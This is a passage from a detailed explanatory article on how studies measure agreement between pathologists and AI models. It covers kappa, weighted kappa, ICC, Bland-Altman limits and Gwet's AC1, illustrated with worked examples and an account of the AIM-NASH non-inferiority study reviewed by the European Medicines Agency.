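where p is the average rate, V is the variance of the individual readers' rates, c is the number of cases per reader and r is the number of readers. With 115 readers, the margin of error around 75.3% was about 1.8 percentage points. With three readers who varied as much, it would have been about 11 points. Giving those three an unlimited number of cases would remove only the second term in the brackets and reduce the margin to about 9 points. Many liver studies have three readers and hundreds of slides, so their confidence intervals can be much too narrow if the calculation treats the readers as fixed.

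Experience also matters, though less than one might expect. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the specialists 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw 20 or more. Matching the first group is therefore an easier test for a model. A model should be compared with the people who would otherwise read the slides, who in drug trials are usually specialists.

Training pathologists tends to raise their agreement. Gawrieh and colleagues showed their pathologists example images and gave them a scoring sheet with written criteria, and the same-reader kappa for ballooning rose from 0.32 to 0.56. Pathologists need some training to score a new feature because they haven't been taught it before. But the result then applies to people with that training, and the researchers should publish the training materials so that others can repeat it. Elmore and colleagues wanted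 to measure ordinary practice, so they gave no standard definitions.

Readers should also be blinded to one another's scores, the model's output and what later happened to the patient, since any of these could bias their scores. People who see a model's score first may lean towards it, a tendency known as automation bias. Whether to show clinical details is harder to decide, because withholding them makes the test purer but less like practice, where a pathologist usually knows at least the patient's age and the type of biopsy. Either way, all readers should get the same details.

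If the same person reads a slide twice, there must be a long enough gap, called the washout period, for them to forget the first reading. Bauer, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested a slide scanner in *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* and took several steps to keep readers from relying on memory. Readers waited more than 14 days between sessions, saw each image in a different orientation each time, and also read images from 12 decoy slides that did not count toward the results. The pathologist who chose the slides did not read them for the study.

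Two weeks may still be too short for pathologists to forget memorable cases. In a study of the viewing software for AIM-NASH, three pathologists read liver biopsies on a screen and then, two weeks later, on glass. Their average kappa for lobular inflammation between the two readings was 0.761, well above the published range of 0.227 to 0.60. The pathologists may have been unusually consistent or remembered some cases, or the cases may have been easier to tell apart. All three read the screen version first, so any effect of practice or memory would favour the same format. Having half the readers start with glass would have balanced this effect between the formats.

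It is also worth asking readers how difficult they find each case. In the breast study, pathologists matched the specialists in 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder. The study didn't allow them to ask a colleague about the harder cases, as they could have in practice.

### Consecutive and hand-picked cases

A consecutive series includes every eligible patient over some period, so it has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the clinic, but it may contain very few examples of the difficult diagnoses. Atypia makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, so Elmore and colleagues chose their cases at random within each diagnosis and made atypia 30% of the total.

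Enriching the sample gave a precise figure for atypia but lowered the overall figure. If a clinic's biopsies were 65% benign, 6% atypia, 5% DCIS and 24% invasive cancer, and pathologists did as well on each category as in the study, their overall agreement would be 87% rather than 75.3%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of cases, so when a study enriches its sample, the results for each category are more useful than the total.

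Case mix affects kappa and similar measures in a less obvious way. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, distinguish agreement, meaning how close to identical the scores are, from reliability, which is how well the scores tell patients apart. They define reliability as

variance between patients / total variance of the measurements

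The same reading errors reduce reliability more when patients differ less. In a study with equal numbers of patients at fibrosis stages 0 to 4, the variance between patients is 2. If reading errors add a variance of 0.5, reliability is 2/2.5, or 0.80. In a trial that enrols equal numbers at stages 2 and 3, the variance between patients is only 0.25, so the same errors give a reliability of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Kappa tends to fall in the same way. The developers of AIM-NASH selected about 50 cases at each fibrosis stage for one of their tests. This is sensible for checking every stage, but the resulting kappa may be higher than the tool would achieve in a trial with a narrower range of patients.

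Hand-picking can also make cases easier. The specialists in the breast study chose the slide that best represented their diagnosis of each case, whereas a pathologist at work has to find the important slide among several. But a pathologist at work can also order more sections or another stain, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear. Bauer and colleagues had readers look for 23 features, including fat cells and cartilage cells, in areas already marked out. Different readers agreed on more than 90% of them. As in the recognition test for TAF, they didn't have to search whole slides, which made agreement easier.

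A study also needs a rule for slides that pathologists cannot score. In one AIM-NASH test, the consensus readers judged 19 of 250 H&E slides impossible to evaluate, and the analysis used the other 231. Excluding such slides is reasonable if pathologists will reject them in practice, but a model used without that check would score them anyway.

A good compromise is to collect a consecutive series for the overall figures and an enriched set for the rare or difficult categories, and to report the two separately.

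### How many cases it takes to find a rare error

If a model misses a fraction m of cancers, the chance that it misses none in n independent cancers is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 cancers, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no misses in 300 cancers is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. When there are no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a study would need about 3,000 cancers without a miss to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

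Only cases in which the error could occur count towards n. If 10% of biopsies contain cancer, it takes 3,000 biopsies to get 300 cancers. The breast study's pool had 23 invasive cancers, so a model that found all of them could still miss up to 12% of invasive cancers in other biopsies. One AIM-NASH test set contained only two biopsies with the highest grade of lobular inflammation. Even if the tool had scored both correctly, its true error rate on that grade could have been as high as 78%.

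The cases must also be independent, so patches or slides from the same patient do not count as separate cases. Gerke and colleagues describe a project on coronary arteries in which two readers assessed 2,625 stained areas, but these came from five vessels in only three patients. Similarly, the 3,000 possible tumour buds came from 46 patients, all of whom already had budding noted in their routine diagnosis.

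Averages can also hide rare errors on one kind of abnormality among successes on another. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, summarises work by Dippel and colleagues on models that look for unusual findings in gut biopsies. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes. A single miss rate for all abnormalities would depend mostly on how many of each kind the researchers had included.

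### Scanners, stains and hospitals

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that differences in staining and scanning between hospitals are most dangerous when the hospitals also have different patients. Suppose hospital A supplies 500 slides, 90% of them malignant, and hospital B supplies 500, 10% of them malignant. A model that recognises only the hospital, and labels every slide from A malignant and every slide from B benign, will agree with the pathologists on 900 of the 1,000 slides. Dividing the slides at random into training and test sets won't expose the problem, because both sets contain slides from both hospitals, but checking the results within each hospital will reveal that the model gives all of its slides the same label.

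Foundation models retain a lot of this information. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five tissue sources, mostly hospitals and tissue suppliers. They used each model's embeddings to predict where a patch came from. With Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the source correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83%. Always guessing the most common source would have been right for 25% of patches.

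The team also introduced a robustness index. For each patch, it takes the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counts how many share its cancer type and how many share its source:

R = neighbours of the same cancer type / neighbours from the same source

with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than source on which patches the model treats as similar. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a value of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

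This affected the diagnoses. When a classifier confused breast and colon cancer, the team checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If source had no influence, 20% of them would have come from the same source as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. Some of the signal might reflect real differences between the patients at each place, but the classifier could still make these errors at a hospital whose patients were not in the training data.

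Later tests cover more models and hospitals. PathoROB, a public benchmark, includes 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports the results for 20 foundation models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a version of the index where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to do better (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for hospital differences, even together, did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. Exact scores depend on the set-up. For instance, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) counts 25 neighbours instead of 50. The ranking of models seems steadier. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*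 compared 20 models on three benchmarks with a new measure and found similar rankings on each (correlation about 0.90).

The practical solution is to keep whole hospitals out of the training data, test the model on their slides and report results for each hospital. If performance drops, researchers can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Scanning the same glass slides on several machines isolates the scanner's effect, as Bauer and colleagues did when they scanned 69 slides at three sites. Their readers were pathologists, who adjust easily to a slightly pinker image, so a scanner that suits pathologists still has to be tested with the model. The European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH only for slides from one scanner, the Aperio AT2.

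The stain can change the reference standard as well as the model's score. Bokhorst and colleagues showed experts the same 150 possible tumour buds in H&E and in the keratin stain. On average, an expert counted 54 as buds in H&E and 70 in the keratin stain. Developers who train a model on labels from one stain and test it against readings from the other could mistake this difference for a model error.

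### Reporting guidelines

Two checklists cover most of these choices. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, apply to studies of how consistently people or instruments score the same cases. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) has 15 items. Researchers have to describe the kind of reader they want to draw conclusions about, the readers' training and experience, and how they sampled the cases and chose the numbers of readers, cases and repeat readings. They also have to report the interval between readings, the clinical information available, the blinding, whether readers worked independently, and the statistical uncertainty of the results.

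STARD-AI applies to studies that test an AI system's diagnoses against a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, developed it with more than 240 contributors by adding or changing 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. STARD-AI requires authors to justify their reference standard and to state whether whoever set it could see the AI's results. They must also state whether the cases were consecutive, random or chosen for convenience, who labelled them and which devices captured the images. Other items cover unclear results, the intended sample size, errors and bias, and how any outside test data differ from the training data. A study that measures agreement among pathologists and then tests a model against their consensus should follow both guidelines.

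Completing a checklist doesn't make a study valid, and authors sometimes leave items blank. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a test based on sound recordings, the spaces for the intended sample size and for the analysis of errors and bias are blank. Pittelkow and colleagues are reviewing research since 2015 on reliability and agreement to prepare a new version of GRRAS, but their review of methods excludes work that deals only with automated systems. Researchers who compare models with pathologists will therefore probably still need STARD-AI alongside the new GRRAS.

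## Calculating agreement and reading the result

In the worked example below, two pathologists look for widespread TAF. Researchers can summarise the same readings as 90%, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.69, depending on the formula. All four figures are valid, but each measures something different, and none measures whether the pathologists were right.

### Two readers and a yes-or-no feature

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists independently graded TAF in 258 colon cancers as absent, unifocal, multifocal or widespread. They agreed on whether it was widespread in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. Each pathologist's counts are in the study's supplement. The table below is reconstructed to fit the published agreement rate and kappa, assuming both pathologists called TAF widespread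 equally often.

| | Reader B: widespread | Reader B: not widespread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: widespread | 39 | 13 | 52 |
| Reader A: not widespread | 13 | 193 | 206 |
| Total | 52 | 206 | 258 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which the readers gave the same answer:

(39 + 193) / 258 = 90%

Most of that comes from cases that neither reader called widespread, and two people who never looked at the slides could also have agreed on many of those. Each reader called 52 of 258 cases widespread, or 20.2%. If their calls had been unrelated, both would have said "widespread" in 0.202² = 4.1% of cases and "not widespread" in 0.798² = 63.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers covered:

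κ = (pₒ − p_c) / (1 − p_c) = (0.899 − 0.678) / (1 − 0.678) = 0.69

where pₒ is the observed agreement and p_c the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 when readers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Positive and negative agreement split the result by answer. If a is the number of shared positives, d the number of shared negatives, and b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, then

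positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 78 / 104 = 75%

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c) = 386 / 412 = 94%

So when one reader called TAF widespread, the other disagreed a quarter of the time, which the overall figure of 90% conceals.

Different counts can produce the same two published figures. If reader A had called 62 cases widespread and reader B only 40, with 38 in common, percent agreement, kappa and positive agreement would still round to 90%, 0.69 and 75%. But reader A would be using the top grade about one and a half times as often as reader B, a systematic difference that training might correct. A study should therefore publish the whole table.

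The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends a similar-sounding measure, positive percent agreement, which is the share of the comparator's positives that the new test also calls positive. Its value can depend on which reader is the comparator. In the unequal version, it would be 61% (38/62) with reader A as the comparator and 95% (38/40) with reader B. The guidance also gives an example of two tests that each agree with a comparator on 96.5% of 572 patients, although one picks up 67.8% of the comparator's positives and the other 97.6%.

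L'Imperio and colleagues calculated agreement from the first, independent readings. The pathologists then discussed their disagreements and graded 63 cases as widespread, the top grade. In the reconstruction, at least one of them had already called 65 cases widespread, so nearly every disagreement about that grade must have been settled as widespread. Agreement calculated after such a discussion would be misleading. The FDA makes this point about studies that use a further test to settle disagreements and then revise the table. Such revision can only turn disagreements into agreements, so even settling them by coin flip would raise the measured agreement.

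### How common the feature is

Kappa depends heavily on how often the readers call the feature present. In the next table, agreement stays at 90% and both readers call the feature present equally often.

| Cases each reader calls positive | Chance agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 5% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0% |

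In the last row, each reader calls 5% of cases positive and they disagree on 10%, so they never agree on a positive case. The kappa of just below zero describes this result fairly, unlike the 90% raw agreement.

Kappa can fall when a feature is rarer, even if the readers are just as accurate. Suppose two readers are each right 95% of the time, whether or not the feature is present, and make their errors independently. They will agree on 90.5% of cases however common the feature is, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half the patients have the feature and 0.45 if 5% do. A low kappa for a rare feature may therefore reflect careless readers, or only that there are so few true positives that a few errors lower kappa sharply. Positive agreement also falls when the feature is rarer, so it can't distinguish between these explanations either.

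*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a published example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners decided whether the drainage angle in dogs' eyes was too abnormal for the dogs to breed. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. They had agreed on "yes" for 52 dogs and on "no" for one, so their agreement on "no" was 22%. When Kowalska's team recalculated kappa with the same seven disagreements but with the shared answers split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", it rose to 0.77.

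The same thing happens with human tissue. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), Humaran, Castillo and colleagues had two pathologists assess images of 146 breast specimens from a microscope that scans fresh tissue. In 98.6% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether the image was good enough to use, with a kappa of 0.651. They agreed on whether cancer was present in 97.3% of cases, but with a higher kappa of 0.942. Unusable images were rare (the team excluded two), so kappa for image quality depended on a few specimens.

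### Ordered grades

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. For a fibrosis stage, that makes a reading of 1 against 2 as bad as a reading of 0 against 4. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that reader A puts in grade i and reader B in grade j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is 0 when the grades match. Otherwise it is the difference between the grades (linear weights) or the square of that difference (quadratic weights).

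Suppose two pathologists grade 100 cases like this:

| | B: absent | B: limited | B: widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: absent | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| A: limited | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| A: widespread | 0 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 70 cases. Ordinary kappa is 0.52, linear weighted kappa 0.66 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.78. The weighted values are higher because all 30 disagreements are by a single grade, whereas chance would also produce many two-grade disagreements. Quadratic weights count a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the data and state them. The European Medicines Agency's *Written responses to second list of issues*, from its review of AIM-NASH, noted conflicting statements about which type of kappa applied.

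Merging grades also changes the result. Reducing the pathologists' scores to absent or present raises agreement to 80%, with a kappa of 0.60. Merging absent with limited gives 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.73, because most of the disagreements were between those two grades and no longer count. Merging can also lower kappa if most of the disagreements are between grades that stay separate.

The TAF study shows the same effect. The two pathologists agreed in 72% of cases over all four grades, and in 90% when the lower three were merged. Kappa for separating widespread TAF from the lower three grades was 0.69, but it fell to 0.58 when cases with no TAF were left out. L'Imperio and colleagues emphasise the 0.69 because they consider "widespread" the most relevant threshold for prognosis. But their planned survival analysis divided cases one grade lower, between unifocal and multifocal TAF, and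 0.69 doesn't measure how reliably the pathologists made that distinction.

### Measurements on a continuous scale

Some features are measurements, such as the percentage of tumour cells that stain for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Researchers often report the correlation between two sets of measurements, but correlation only shows how closely they follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Suppose a pathologist scores five tumours at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and a model scores them at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The correlation is 1, although the model scores every tumour 10 points too high. If doctors treated patients with scores above 25%, they would treat the second patient based on the model's score but not the pathologist's.

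The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take this offset into account. For absolute agreement, it is

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between readers + error variance)

In the example, the variance between patients is 250, the variance between the two readers' averages is 50 and there is no other error, so the ICC is 250/300, or 0.83. Another version, the ICC for consistency, leaves out the variance between readers, so it would be 1 here. It suits studies where only the ranking of patients matters.

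*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists three further choices: whether the same readers score every case, whether they represent a larger group of readers, and whether the result describes one reader or the average of several. An average is usually more reliable than a single reading, so an ICC for the average of five pathologists would overstate reliability at a hospital where only one reads each case. According to the paper, an ICC is impossible to interpret if the researchers don't report these choices. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of cases.

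Bland–Altman limits avoid this problem by describing the differences in the units of the score. Researchers subtract one measurement from the other for every case and calculate

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between the limits of agreement. In *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*, pathologists working without AI had an ICC of 0.70. Their scores were on average 2.7 percentage points below the reference, with limits from 15.6 points below to 10.2 above. A tumour with a reference score of 30% could therefore get a reading anywhere from about 14% to 40%. That range includes the 20% cut-off that the study also used to split the scores, and kappa at that cut-off was only 0.40.

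The small average difference also masked errors that varied with the reference value. The line that the study fitted to the unaided scores predicts that pathologists would, on average, score a tumour correctly if its reference value was 10%, but give 29% if it was 40%. Researchers should publish a plot of the differences against the size of the score alongside the limits of agreement, because it would show such a trend.

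In *Development of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Tool for Automated Assessment of Cellularity*, D'Abbronzo, D'Antonio and colleagues (2024) compared a model with five expert pathologists at estimating how much of the bone marrow in 40 biopsies was blood-forming tissue. Lin's concordance coefficient ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Like the ICC for absolute agreement, it falls when one set of scores is consistently higher. They also found it reassuring that the differences lay within the Bland–Altman limits, but the limits are calculated from those same differences, so about 95% will lie inside them however bad the agreement is. Researchers should instead check whether the limits are narrow enough for the clinical decision, and decide in advance how narrow that is.

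The choice of measure depends mainly on the kind of score.

| Kind of score | Example | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Widespread TAF | Percent agreement, kappa, positive and negative agreement |
| Categories without an order | Tumour type | Percent agreement, kappa, agreement for each category |
| Ordered grades | Fibrosis stage | Weighted kappa, with the full table |
| Measurements | Percentage of Ki-67-positive cells | ICC for absolute agreement, Bland–Altman limits |

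Cohen's kappa applies to two readers. For three or more, researchers can average it over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, which ignores the order of the grades. Krippendorff's alpha also works for ordered grades and measurements, and allows for missing readings.

### What "substantial" means

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the categories as poor for values of zero or less, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. Other scales label the same values differently. The dog examiners' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on this scale but "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues cite.

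These scales can't account for what happens to the patient. A kappa of 0.69 may be good enough for choosing which slides a second pathologist should look at, but too low for deciding who gets chemotherapy. The labels also don't adjust for how common the feature is, so agreement between the two imaginary readers who were right 95% of the time would be "almost perfect" in one hospital and "moderate" in another.

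L'Imperio and colleagues compare their agreement of 0.69 for TAF with published values of 0.23 to 0.28 for lymphovascular invasion (tumour cells inside small vessels) and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding. The gap between TAF and lymphovascular invasion is large and probably at least partly real. But the studies differed in their readers, their cases and how often the features occurred, so a fair comparison would need the same pathologists to score all three features on the same slides.

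### Gwet's AC1

Because kappa can be low when agreement is high, some statisticians prefer an alternative by Kilem Gwet. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of cases that the two readers call positive. Gwet assumed that readers are certain about some cases and flip a coin for the others, and treated an even mix of positive and negative answers as a sign of more guessing. For the TAF table γ is 0.32, which gives an AC1 of 0.85.

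Supporters of Gwet's AC1 like its stability as prevalence changes. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement at every prevalence, while the paradox in kappa became evident above 60%. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses co-authored by Gwet, cites well-documented statistical problems with kappa as its reason for testing AC1.

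Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that γ is the disagreement expected between two unrelated readers with the same rate of positive calls. AC1 therefore rises as a feature becomes rarer, even though high agreement is then easier to reach by chance. In the earlier table, where agreement is fixed at 90%, AC1 would rise from 0.80 in the first row to 0.89 in the last, where the readers never agree on a positive case. In a similar example of theirs, two readers each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

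This objection seems decisive for rare features that matter to patients, since AC1 can be very high even when the readers can't find the feature at all. It also means that the Landis and Koch labels don't apply to AC1. On their scale, the same TAF readings would be "substantial" with kappa and "almost perfect" with AC1. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2pₒ − 1, so 90% agreement always gives 0.80, which adds nothing to the percentage. Kappa reported with positive and negative agreement is more informative than either alternative.

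### Confidence intervals

An agreement figure from a limited number of cases is an estimate. A simple 95% confidence interval for kappa is

κ ± 1.96 × √[pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n] / (1 − p_c)

where n is the number of cases. For the reconstructed TAF table it runs from 0.57 to 0.80, almost the same as the published interval of 0.58 to 0.80. Even with 258 cases, then, the data are compatible with agreement anywhere from "moderate" to the top of "substantial". The interval doesn't allow for a different pair of pathologists.

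The formula for the confidence interval can fail when there are few cases or when kappa is close to 1. For the right eyes in the dog study, Kowalska and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 1.17, which is impossible because kappa cannot exceed 1. Bootstrapping avoids such results. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the study's cases, allowing repeats, recalculates kappa, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. If patients contribute several slides or patches, the computer should draw patients with all their slides or patches, because otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow. Humaran and colleagues bootstrapped their kappa of 0.355 for recognising image artefacts and got an interval from 0.143 to 0.547, which is so wide that their study gives only a rough estimate of how well pathologists agree on artefacts.

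Some published intervals are far too narrow. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 lung cancers for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, with a reported interval from 0.612 to 0.616. All three pathologists agreed in only 124 cases, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives an interval of about 0.54 to 0.68, which is 35 times as wide. Gwet warns in *Large-sample variance of Fleiss’ generalized kappa* that several statistics packages use a variance formula that is not valid for confidence intervals around Fleiss' kappa. Whatever the cause here, an interval that narrow from 199 cases is suspect, and it could distort any later test of whether a model is non-inferior to pathologists.

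### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely a test's results match when it is repeated under the same conditions. A locked model, whose internal settings no longer change, normally does the same arithmetic each time it receives the same image, so the ten identical runs of AIM-MASH are expected of working software. Perfect repeatability does not show that the results are correct, because a program that assigned fibrosis stages by the last digit of the file name would also have a kappa of 1.

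Poor repeatability reveals errors. If a pathologist gives different yes-or-no answers on 20% of slides at a second reading, one of the two answers on each of those slides must be wrong, so the average accuracy of the two rounds can't exceed 90%. But a pathologist can repeat every answer and still have any accuracy from 0 to 100%. Rescanning the slides can only show whether the score is stable. Measuring accuracy requires a comparison with a reference standard, and errors shared with that standard can inflate the result. In one of the FDA's worked examples, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong on seven of those 211.

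Reports sometimes overlook these distinctions and compare figures on different scales. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, notes that AIM-MASH exceeded an 85% benchmark for repeatability and describes this as better than pathologists' agreement with themselves, such as a kappa of 0.72 for liver fat. But in the TAF example, a kappa of 0.69 corresponded to 90% agreement, so pathologists with a kappa of 0.72 may well have exceeded 85% too.

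## Testing whether a model agrees with experts as well as experts do

The fairest way to judge a model's kappa is to have people score the same slides and measure their agreement with the same reference standard. PathAI, the Boston company that developed AIM-NASH, did this with liver biopsies from completed drug trials. The European Medicines Agency published the results in its 2025 opinion qualifying the tool. Qualification means the agency can accept the tool's scores as valid evidence when a company applies for approval of a MASH drug.

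### MASH and its four scores

MASH often affects people with obesity or type 2 diabetes. It can lead to cirrhosis, liver failure, liver cancer, a transplant or death.

Pathologists give each biopsy four scores. They score steatosis (fat) and lobular inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning from 0 to 2, then add these three into an activity score from 0 to 8. They score fibrosis separately, from 0 (no scarring) to 4 (cirrhosis). Many trials admit only patients with fibrosis at stage 2 or 3 and an activity score of at least 4, with at least one point for each component. Patients have another biopsy after treatment. They typically count as responders if the disease has resolved without worsening fibrosis, or if fibrosis has fallen by at least one stage without worsening disease activity.

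An error of one grade can admit an ineligible patient to a trial or make a patient who did not respond look like a responder. Suppose that 30% of patients truly respond to a drug and 15% to a placebo. If pathologists misjudge one in five responders and one in five non-responders, they will record rates of 38% and 29%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9, and the trial needs more than three times as many patients to detect it.

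Trials try to limit such errors by having two or three pathologists read each biopsy. With AIM-NASH, a single pathologist reviews the tool's scores instead. The EMA expects this to make readings more consistent, so that trials can get clear results from fewer patients.

### The accuracy study

PathAI tested the model in stages. It started with 632 cases from one trial, with no pass mark written down in advance, and then used a second set with a pass mark. After fixing the model's settings, it checked that the trial software gave the same scores as the development software, and that pathologists read slides as well on screen as on glass. The three main studies then covered the model's scores, the areas it highlights on the slide, and the whole procedure with a pathologist.

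The first of these, the accuracy study, used 607 samples from three trials. Two panels, each with two expert liver pathologists, divided the slides between them. When the two experts on a panel disagreed, a third settled the score without knowing about the disagreement. At least three other pathologists also read each case independently. PathAI then calculated, for each feature,

d = κ(model, panel) − κ(individual readers, panel)

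using kappas with linear weights, and averaging over the individual readers. The non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that the study would accept, was 0.1. The model passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for d lay above −0.1, and counted as superior if it lay above 0. This is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none, which is easy to achieve with a small study. In a non-inferiority design, a small study has a wide interval and will probably fail.

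| Feature | Model and panel | Individuals and panel | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.679 | 0.724 | −0.045 (−0.095 to 0.006) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.010 (−0.063 to 0.104) |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.168 (0.098 to 0.252) |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.024 (−0.023 to 0.088) |

The model was superior for ballooning and non-inferior for the rest. Steatosis passed narrowly, and would have failed with a margin of 0.09.

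PathAI gave two reasons for setting the margin at 0.1. The first was that the usual verbal labels for kappa cover bands 0.2 wide, so 0.1 is half a band. This is a weak reason because the bands are arbitrary. The second is better because it reflects how much experts vary. Among three experts who had scored an earlier set of slides, the best-matched and worst-matched pairs differed in kappa by 0.10 for fibrosis, 0.15 for ballooning and 0.18 for steatosis. But the difference for inflammation was only 0.08, less than the margin. A fixed margin is also more lenient when agreement is low. A drop of 0.1 would remove a quarter of the individual readers' kappa for inflammation but only a seventh for steatosis. The European Medicines Agency accepted both reasons, but neither shows how many patients a trial would misclassify if the tool's kappa were 0.1 lower.

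### Why beating individual readers is weaker than being right

A model can agree with a panel more often than individual readers do and still be less accurate than they are, if it repeats the panel's errors. For example, a panel might judge whether a feature is present in 100 biopsies and get 10 wrong. A reader who is right on 80, and whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, would agree with the panel on about 74. A model that repeats the panel's 10 errors and makes 15 others would be right on only 75 but agree with the panel on 85.

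AIM-NASH might share some of its panels' errors, because it learned from pathologists in PathAI's network, and PathAI chose the panel experts partly on the results of their earlier liver work for the company. Another, more favourable explanation for its good results is that the model leaves out individual pathologists' biases, so its scores should be close to the middle of expert opinion, as a panel's usually are. This makes it a good substitute for a panel, but it doesn't prove that the cells it counts are really ballooned. PathAI itself calls the gold standard "imperfect" in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* and warns against treating agreement with it as true sensitivity and specificity.

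The European Medicines Agency also objected to the comparison because AIM-NASH and one pathologist would replace the panel in a trial, so matching the panel closely matters more than outperforming individual readers. A better benchmark is how well a second panel would match the first. The agency's opinion cites a 2021 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which two panels of three experts scored the same 100 biopsies. The kappas between the panels were 0.83 for steatosis, 0.46 for inflammation, 0.51 for ballooning and 0.71 for fibrosis. By this standard, AIM-NASH does well on ballooning, slightly worse on inflammation and fibrosis, and clearly worse on steatosis. The comparison is rough because AIM-NASH was tested on different slides.

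In its later study of the whole procedure, PathAI made a more direct comparison by combining the individual readers' scores into a second panel. The tool's agreement with the original panel was somewhat lower than the second panel's, though within 0.1 of it on every feature. PathAI (2025) advertises the tool as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", which is true only if a difference of that size is allowed.

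Comparisons with older studies are even less certain. Kleiner and colleagues reported kappas of 0.84 and 0.75 for fibrosis in 2005 and 2019, well above AIM-NASH's 0.65. PathAI first told the agency that these studies had used linear weights, as its own did, but in January 2024 it corrected this to a different method, which tends to give higher values. The agency still described the weights as linear in the opinion it adopted a year later. Sanyal's two panels had a kappa for fibrosis of 0.82 with quadratic weights and 0.71 with linear ones, so much of AIM-NASH's apparent shortfall may come from how kappa was calculated.

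### Judging the highlighted areas

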